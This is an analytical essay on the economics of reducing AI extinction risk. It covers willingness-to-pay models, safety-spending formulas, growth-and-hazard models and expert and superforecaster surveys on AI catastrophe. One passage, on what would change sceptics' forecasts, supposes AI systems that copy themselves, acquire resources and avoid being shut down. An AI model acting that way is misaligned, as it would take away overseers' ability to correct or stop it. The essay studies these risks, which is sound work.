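
Growiec and Prettner estimate that the United States would pay $17.3 trillion a year, or 64% of its GDP, if countries shared the 92% payment in proportion to their consumption.

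The result for the two 1% risks is the most relevant to people who think AI is fairly safe. The planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to remove them at every growth rate and discount rate in the paper:

| Growth after takeover | 0.2% discounting | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 50% | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| 30% a year | 96% | 52% | 25% | 18% |
| 40% a year | 98% | 61% | 29% | 20% |

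Putting an immediate risk of 0.01% into the formula gives a payment of about 0.2% of consumption a year. That is still a lot of money, but it is a fiftieth of the 10% that Growiec and Prettner present as following from the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk of doom below 0.01%. Their figure is too high for his views because the two 1% risks behind it apply only after a takeover. In the scenario they invented to match LeCun's estimate, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 1% chance of taking over. The probability of a takeover is therefore only 0.5%, which brings the total risk down to about 0.01%.

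The discount rate matters because much of the value lies far in the future. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, nearly half of total welfare comes more than 40 years after the takeover, when most people who lived through it would be dead. A good deal of what the planner would give up is therefore for the sake of future generations.

The risk of extinction may itself raise the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that a family can outlast any one member by having children, but nobody's descendants survive extinction. Extinction risk therefore gives even people who care about their descendants a reason to put less weight on the future. They conclude that a greater risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

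A small reduction in a continuing extinction risk is worth more when the risk is low, but removing the risk completely is worth more when it is high. Suppose each year of human survival is worth one unit and the discount rate is 1%. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 units, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 2.6 units. With a yearly risk of 4%, the future is worth 20 units and the same cut adds 0.4. Removing the risk completely adds 50 units if the yearly risk was 1% and 80 if it was 4%.

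Other extinction risks reduce what the planner would pay for AI safety, but only slightly at ordinary discount rates. A background risk of 20% per century, the figure Thorstad used, has the same effect as adding about 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, the payment for removing a 10% AI risk would fall from 87.5% to 86.6%.

### The level at which life has no value

A ln C₀ of 10.76 means consumption at the time of the takeover is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. If people consume $56,000 a year, Jones's figure for the United States, life has no value at about $1.20 a year. Growiec and Prettner describe this level as a subsistence threshold, below which a person dies, but nobody could survive on $1.20 a year. Perhaps they measured consumption in dollars, which would set the threshold at one dollar.

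The threshold also determines how much a year of life is worth. With log utility, a year of life is worth ln C₀ times a year's consumption, or nearly 11 times here. Hall, Jones and Klenow used six times in their work on Covid. For an American with 40 years left, the paper's threshold implies a value of life of about $24 million if future years aren't discounted, which is more than twice Jones's $10 million.

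Suppose instead that life loses its value at a hundredth of today's consumption, or $560 a year. A year of life is then worth 4.6 times a year's consumption, and 40 years are worth about $10 million, in line with Jones. The payment for removing an immediate 10% risk becomes

1 − exp(−0.1 × (4.6 + 10)) = 77%

compared with 87.5% before. The change is modest because fast growth contributes 10 to the sum in brackets whatever the threshold. The threshold has more effect when growth is slower. The last column of this table uses 5% growth and 5% discounting, which give the smallest payment in the paper for the two 1% risks:

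| Threshold, if people consume $56,000 | Payment for a 10% immediate risk | Payment for a 1% immediate risk | Smallest payment for the two 1% risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 a year | 87.5% | 19% | 12% |
| $56 a year | 82% | 16% | 8% |
| $560 a year | 77% | 14% | 6% |

The "at least 10%" result therefore depends on a threshold that the paper neither states nor defends.

Estimates of the VSL don't settle which threshold is right. Discounting later years at 3% lowers the $24 million from the $1.20 threshold to about $14 million, almost exactly the value that US agencies now use, but $1.20 is absurd as a description of subsistence. The $560 threshold is more plausible as subsistence, but the same discounting lowers its $10 million to about $6 million, just below the bottom of the range used by the Department of Health and Human Services. A single logarithmic curve may not be able to describe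 both how people value small risks and how they would feel about extreme poverty.

### How much risk the planner would accept

So far the planner has had no way to stop the takeover. Growiec and Prettner also ask when a planner who could prevent it would choose to let it happen. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With one, it grows by 30%, but everyone may die at once. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the two options have equal expected welfare:

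highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without takeover / welfare after a safe takeover)

With log utility and 3% discounting, welfare is 378 without a takeover and 692 after a safe one. The planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 378/692, or 45%. With θ at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner treat as realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

Such a small change in θ has this effect because utility has an upper limit when θ is above 1. With θ = 1.5, the utility of a year is 2(1 − 1/√C), which can never exceed 2. When consumption is 47,000 times the threshold, utility is already 1.991, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life less than half a percent better. Total welfare is 66.43 without a takeover and 66.62 after a safe one, a gain of about 0.28%, which a 0.28% chance of losing everything would cancel. Log utility has no upper limit, and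 each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

Jones had found a similar sensitivity to θ in a 2024 paper on trading growth against extinction risk. But in this model the limits also depend heavily on the threshold:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, $1.20 threshold | Highest acceptable risk, $560 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

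With a $560 threshold, people today are further from the upper limit of utility than with the paper's threshold, so they have more to gain from growth. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept 22 times as much risk. This would include a takeover with a 5% risk of extinction, which would be far too dangerous under the paper's threshold.

A higher θ also makes the planner less willing to accept delayed extinction. With log utility, the planner would accept a takeover that was certain to end in extinction if the extinction came at least 42 years later. With θ = 1.5, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. At 3% discounting, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction.

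A θ above 1 also raises the payments, which is why Growiec and Prettner call their log-utility figures conservative. They write that with a higher θ the planner would give up almost all consumption. With θ = 1.5 and their own threshold, removing an immediate 1% risk would be worth 99.5% of consumption, which would leave an American with less than $300 in the first year. With the $560 threshold, the payment is 60%. In the model, people close to the upper limit of utility lose little of it even in drastic poverty, until their consumption approaches the threshold.

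Some evidence suggests that θ is below 1. Lashkari's figures, for example, imply estimates of 0.3 to 0.8. The model gives no meaningful answer for those values because, with 30% growth and 3% discounting, welfare after a safe takeover becomes infinite once θ is 0.9 or lower, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their results are "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. They also concede that θ in their utility function measures both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to trade consumption in one year for consumption in another. Evidence about how people save can therefore change how much extinction risk the planner accepts, even though the two have little to do with each other.

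### What the payments would have to buy

In the model, the planner eliminates the risk by giving up a share of consumption, and there is no equivalent of Jones's mitigation function. The payments are therefore the most the planner would give up to avoid extinction, rather than the optimal amount to spend on reducing the risk.

The timing of the payments is also unrealistic. They begin at the takeover and continue for ever, but an immediate risk is over once the takeover has happened. Spending would have to come earlier to be useful, and Growiec and Prettner themselves say that the safety problems must be solved before AI takes over. If people made all the payments in the ten years before the takeover, removing a 1% risk would be worth about 45% of consumption in each of those years, instead of 19% for ever.

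Growiec and Prettner compare their estimates of what a social planner would pay with figures for actual effort, such as the $50 million spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI and the roughly 400 people working on alignment in 2022. They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". That conclusion holds only if more spending would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost.

Suppose people spend 1% of consumption on safety in each of the ten years before a takeover. Under the paper's welfare function and threshold, with log utility and 30% growth after the takeover, this spending must lower the risk of extinction by 0.017 percentage points (about 1 in 6,000) to break even. With the $560 threshold and 1.75% growth instead, it must lower the risk by 0.066 points (about 1 in 1,500). Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the same spending would lower a 1% risk by about 0.033 points,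 which is enough in the first case but only half of what the second requires.

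## How the best share changes as people grow richer

Jones's 1.8% and the social planner's payments apply to one level of income. Growth models show how the answer changes as incomes rise. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so that a richer society puts safety ahead of further growth. The best rate of consumption growth may then be well below the feasible rate, and in some cases zero.

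The result depends on risk aversion, θ. When θ is above 1, extra goods lose value faster than extra years of life as people get richer. Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, the figure that Hall, Jones and Klenow used for Covid. The standard utility function then gives these multiples as people get richer:

| θ | Today | Twice as rich | Ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
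| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 6 | 25.5 | 650 |

In Jones's three-factor rule for AI spending, the best share rises roughly in proportion to this multiple. If the risk and the elasticity stay the same and θ is 2, doubling everyone's income would raise a best share of 0.18% of consumption to about 0.4%. Incomes take 35 years to double at 2% growth a year, but less than three years at the 30% growth that Growiec and Prettner imagine after an AI takeover.

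Jones finds some support for this in health spending. In a 2013 *Research Summary* for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), he points out that health's share of GDP has risen in every rich country with data. This fits the theory, but ageing populations and better medicine could also explain it. The estimates that Lashkari cites suggest instead that the VSL rises no faster than income. If they are right, growth alone gives no reason to raise safety's share. These estimates bear more directly on the question than estimates of θ from saving or share prices, because they measure how the value of life itself changes with income.

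### A hazard that people can pay to reduce

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to be safe. Aschenbrenner (2019) offered an economic explanation in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which was that people are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, the yearly hazard, or chance of an existential catastrophe, is

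hazard = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the danger.

If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard when people go on consuming the same share. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, the share they consume, x, halves, and so does the hazard. The model requires β to be greater than α because otherwise people could reduce the hazard only by consuming less than before.

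A planner chooses x at each moment. Cutting consumption by 1% lowers the hazard by about β%, so at the best choice

C^(1−θ) = β × hazard × V

where C is consumption and V is the value of humanity's future. The left-hand side is the utility lost through a small percentage cut in consumption, and the right-hand side is the value of the safety gained. When θ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks as people get richer, while V approaches an upper limit. The hazard therefore has to fall. If θ is 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves it.

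The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future years. That chance is above zero only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep X finite. If θ is above 1, the hazard shrinks by a steady percentage each year, and X is finite. If θ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and X is infinite. If θ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, so X is also infinite. Catastrophe is therefore certain eventually if θ is 1 or less.

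Safety's share has to approach 100% for this to happen. With α = 1, β = 2, θ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year, the share that people consume eventually falls by 1.2% a year and the hazard by 0.4% a year. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, because technology improves faster than the share shrinks.

At first, people are so poor that they value extra consumption more than extra safety. They spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology until they are rich enough for such spending to be worthwhile. The hazard then falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate one that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In their simulation, the hazard reaches about 0.1% a year by 2024 and peaks at nearly 0.2% around 2049, when spending on safety begins.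 The chance of surviving forever from 2024 onward is about 65%.

Thorstad thought an earlier draft made the best case for a time of perils, according to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*. But that draft tied the danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers much of this objection. The optimistic result still requires θ > 1 and β > α, and a long record of rising danger cannot confirm either condition.

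### Why faster growth can lower total risk

If the hazard depends on the level of technology, faster growth reduces the time people spend at each dangerous level. Permanent stagnation at a hazard of 0.1% a year would leave a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology in 2024 raises the hazard at once but removes ten years of exposure. On net, the chance of long-term survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth also makes people richer sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to protect it now. In their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which "may easily be high".

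This applies only if every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops from positive to zero. Speeding up AI but not the defences against it looks more like this example than like balanced growth. The model is also not an argument against regulation, because growth makes people safer in it partly by leading them to accept strict rules sooner.

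### Risk that comes with progress

Some dangers come from developing new technology rather than from living with existing technology. For example, training a much more capable AI system might be dangerous once, no matter how long people then use it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they call the danger that builds up over time state risk. Jones's 2016 paper includes a "Russian roulette" model of transition risk, in which each new discovery carries a small chance of disaster.

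Suppose two experiments each have a 1% chance of ending humanity. The total risk is about 2% whether they run in the same year or ten years apart, so faster growth doesn't change it, but stopping before the second experiment halves the risk. If haste makes each experiment riskier, faster growth raises the total risk. For example, if doubling the pace of progress quadruples the yearly risk, people face that higher risk for half as long, so the total doubles.

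Spending on safety can change this, because faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more at each moment. With β = 2 and θ = 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers total risk once safety spending has begun, even if doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 16. This result is hard to believe, and it arises because the model assumes that a single cut in consumption protects against every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this assumption suits some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

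The effect of slowing down also depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and building more capable systems. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that stretch development to 30 months raise that probability by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company cuts the probability to 2% by devoting a year to safety research before resuming development, and then also putting its spare computing power into that research.

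### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should stop using AI to grow faster because the danger is too great. Its risk comes with progress, so speed does not matter but the stopping point does. Round numbers show how such a model works. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of progress. Continuing is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than 1% of the value of life. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If it is worth six times at the start, the results are:

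| θ | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With θ at 2 or 3, people quickly become rich enough that more goods are not worth the danger. Similarly, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model tolerates very little risk once θ is above 1.

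*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, notes in its account of Jones's paper that longer lives could change the answer. With θ = 2 and the same value of life, infinite wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. If AI instead made nobody richer but doubled the remaining life of someone with 40 years left, that person would accept a risk of up to 50%, or a little under 25% if they discounted later years at 3%. Each extra year is as good as the years already at stake, so extra years do not lose value as extra goods do.

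These limits count only people alive today, who would get the longer lives, and leave out people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. The prospect of longer lives makes people willing to take the risk, but it also makes them willing to pay more to reduce it.

### From a growth path to this year's budget

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, taken literally, gives a safety budget of zero until about 2049. Their parameter values imply that the first dollar spent in 2024 would have bought less than 50 cents' worth of safety. But they chose some of those values partly to make the graph clear, and changing β changes the budget a lot.

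In an appendix, they estimate β from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package. The package would cost about 0.064% of world consumption over a decade and lower the risk by at least 5.4% of its initial level, which implies a β of at least 87 rather than 2. With β at 87 and the other values unchanged, the best share to give up in 2024 is about 3.5% of consumption, which would remove about 95% of the hazard. The 3.5% figure is no more reliable than the estimate of zero, because it assumes that spending more than 50 times as much would keep working as well as a small package whose effect Shulman and Thornley had to guess.

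Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the very first safety measures are extremely effective, people should start paying for them immediately, even while the hazard is still rising. This doesn't change the model's long-run path, so the best share for safety can approach 100% in the long run whether it is zero or positive today.

The planner in these models also knows how dangerous each technology is and can adjust the safety share at any moment. AI research may not allow such precise control. If the main danger arrives within ten years, people cannot pay for protection with the higher incomes of 2050. Research that takes years to produce results also has to begin before the planner would see a need for it.

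Competing companies and governments may behave quite differently from a planner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, depends partly on market structure and institutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefits of growth.

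The safety share in their model includes money spent on research and monitoring, as well as consumption that people give up because a rule bans or delays a risky product. For example, a country could raise its safety share a great deal by delaying a profitable AI system for a year, without spending much more public money.

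## Expert and superforecaster probabilities as inputs

All of these models use a probability of catastrophe, and the best budget depends heavily on it. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so people have to estimate the probability by judgement instead of calculating it from past cases. Researchers have collected estimates from AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics.

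### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes its results on AI in a post written with the Institute. The 169 participants, a little over half of them superforecasters, made their own forecasts and then debated them in teams. They could win prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, so on long-range questions the Institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

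The median forecasts were:

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 alive. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Participants last updated their forecasts in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

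In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a final median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The final median among the 11 "concerned" experts was 20%. Because the Institute chose participants who disagreed, these medians don't represent superforecasters or experts in general.

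Surveys reach many more people, but each person gives the questions less thought. In October 2023, Grace et al. surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

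The Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what they thought between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts gave separate forecasts for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds their overall forecasts, which assume neither:

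| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute's summary gives superforecasters' medians for smaller disasters but not for these larger ones. The median superforecaster thought there was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

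AI models now make such forecasts too. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. By then, one model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark, but that benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the researchers' survey question, and the median answer was 10%. At least 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10% is right.

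### How wording and recruitment change the answers

Small changes in a survey question can produce inconsistent answers. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked some researchers only about cases resulting from humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though the first question already included those cases. Limiting the first question to the next 100 years left the median at 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance.

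The public's answers are even less stable. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wondered whether experts' answers would fall too. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect on people used to thinking about probabilities, but had no test to cite. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director conceded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

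Recruitment also affects these probabilities. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts who joined the tournament eventually dropped out. In the 2023 project, the experts on the concerned side came through referrals from that movement and from the project's funder. The researcher survey drew on a broader group, but a reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that only about 15% of those invited had responded and that unworried researchers may have ignored it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

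These problems limit how precise a budget can be, though they don't reveal the true risk. An error that turns 1% into 3% is small compared with the effects of wording, but it is enough to move the best budget from zero to a positive share of GDP.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The 2023 project was designed to find out why. By the end, the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their views. Most of their disagreement was not about the next few years. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, and the answer to one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

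They did disagree about timing. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. Someone who expects the danger to arrive centuries from now has little reason to pay for protection this decade, even if they think the danger is large.

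Their starting points also differed. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more. A reader of the project's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone predicting a break with the past has to. Another reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters counts against it. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle whether to use 0.12% or 20%.

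The sceptics said their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They thought such a finding only about 1% likely. Superforecasters' low estimates in the 2022 tournament also depended partly on an expectation of slow progress. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070, which they thought only 13% likely. Experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

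### How good have their forecasts been?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
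|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize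 problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and clean energy, so the results don't show that experts' estimates of AI risk deserve more weight. People who did better on short-run questions were no more or less worried about long-run risks. Underestimating AI progress also doesn't show that someone has misjudged how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone.

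The record does undermine superforecasters' expectation of slow progress. If powerful AI is now likely well before 2070, their own answers imply that their estimate of extinction by 2100 should be closer to 1% than to 0.38%. An estimate of 1% would still be only a third of what the experts said in 2022.

The one piece of evidence on the other side is that tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But the top fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting events decades away.

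### Converting forecasts into budgets

Jones's model needs the probability of extinction over a period of about ten years, but most forecasts cover much longer. The experts' 3% in 2022 covered 78 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction in any one decade is

1 − 0.97^(10/78) = 0.39%

Skipping this step makes the budget far too large. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend at Jones's baseline values, first as if all of each forecast's risk fell within ten years, then with the risk spread evenly. "Printed" is Jones's formula as published, and "rescaled" uses consistent units. The researchers' forecasts are spread over 100 years because their median was the same with and without a 100-year limit.

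| Forecast | Stated risk | Printed, all within ten years | Rescaled, all within ten years | Risk per decade if spread evenly | Printed, spread evenly | Rescaled, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 5% | 0 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 27% | 3% | 0.39% | 6% | 0 |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | 5% | 33% | 8% | 0.51% | 9% | 0 |
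| AI researchers, 2023, mean | 16.2% | 44% | 21% | 1.8% | 22% | 0 |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | 20% | 46% | 23% | 2.8% | 27% | 2% |

If the units are consistent and the risk is spread evenly over time, this model supports spending only under the most worried group's forecast. Researchers' estimates of 5% and 10% therefore justify spending 8% to 16% of GDP only if all of that risk falls within about ten years.

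Spreading the risk evenly over time is only a rough guide. In 2022, the experts expected little risk before 2030 and more in the following two decades, for which their forecasts imply about 0.54% per decade. Using that figure raises the printed formula's answer from 6% to about 9% of GDP. The rescaled answer is still zero, because spending only becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4% per decade.

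Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. At 10%, the rescaled formula gives 15.8% of GDP. The result depends as much on how soon the danger comes as on how large it is in total.

Catastrophe forecasts need another conversion, because a catastrophe that kills 10% of people gives each person only a 10% chance of dying in it. In the 2022 forecasts, the experts' 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 included a 3% chance of extinction. If the other 9% were disasters that killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk of dying would be

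3% + (0.1 × 9%) = 3.9%

or about a third of the chance of catastrophe. This is a minimum, since some of those disasters would kill more than a tenth. It is also rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.

Applying the same ratio to the 2026 panel, and spreading the risk evenly between 2030 and 2050, gives these figures for the ten years from mid-2026:

| Expert forecast | Chance of AI catastrophe | Average person's risk of dying in it | Printed formula | Rescaled formula |
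|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.8% | 0.25% | under 1% of GDP | 0 |
| Rapid progress | 2.1% | 0.7% | about 12% of GDP | 0 |

Even if every catastrophe killed everyone, the 2.1% probability for rapid progress would be just below the 2.4% cut-off, but above the 1.6% cut-off that applies without Jones's adjustment for delay.

These zeros depend on Jones's assumption that a year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, with no cheap gains at the start, so they don't show that a small, well-chosen programme is a waste of money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, their $10 billion of AI measures would pay for itself if it lowered each American's risk of death over a decade by about 0.00085 percentage points. If extinction is the only danger, the programme would break even by removing about 1/460 of the risk that the 2022 experts' forecast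 implies for one decade, 1/57 of the superforecasters' or 1/18 of the 2023 sceptics'. A first $10 billion could therefore be worthwhile even on the superforecasters' numbers, but a budget of several percent of GDP would be worthwhile only if the risks were much higher or nearer, or the spending much more effective.

When the Institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. But when superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending, they put nuclear war ahead of AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded compared with other risks.

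### Budgeting when forecasters disagree

In Jones's model, a government that trusts several forecasters and is unsure only about the risk should average their probabilities, giving more weight to the forecasters it trusts more, and then find the best budget for that average. This works because the benefit of a given amount of spending is proportional to the risk. Finding the best budget for each forecaster and averaging the budgets gives the wrong answer.

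The error can go either way. Suppose two forecasters are equally credible, and one of them thinks there is no risk in the next ten years. With the rescaled formula:

| The other forecaster's risk | Average of the two best budgets | Best budget for the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% of GDP | 0.6% |
| 20% | 12% of GDP | 16% |

In the first row, the average risk is 2.5%, barely above the level at which spending becomes worthwhile, so averaging the budgets gives a budget that is far too large. In the second row, the average risk is 10%, well above that level. Doubling a 10% risk raises the best budget by only about half, so averaging the budgets gives one that is too small.

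Using the median forecast can be a bigger mistake. If six of ten experts put the risk over the next decade at 0.1% and the other four put it at 10%, the median is 0.1%, which implies spending nothing. If all ten are equally credible, the probability to use is the mean, about 4.1%, and the rescaled formula then gives 6% of GDP. Nearly all of the expected deaths come from the possibility that the four are right, yet the median would still be 0.1% if those four had said 50%.

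Kauk shows that the middle 90% of answers to the researcher survey ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was more than three times the median, so a government that used the median would value any given percentage cut in the risk less than a third as much as one that used the mean.

But the mean gives a lot of influence to people who answer carelessly or belong to an unusually worried group. If one person in a hundred changes their answer from 0% to 100%, the mean rises by one percentage point. The median is more robust, and in the tournament, median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of typical individuals. That result comes from questions about ordinary quantities and events, though, so it is weak evidence about how to combine estimates of 0.1% and 10% for an event that would do enormous harm. A better approach is to take the mean of the groups' probabilities, weighted by how much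 one trusts each group.

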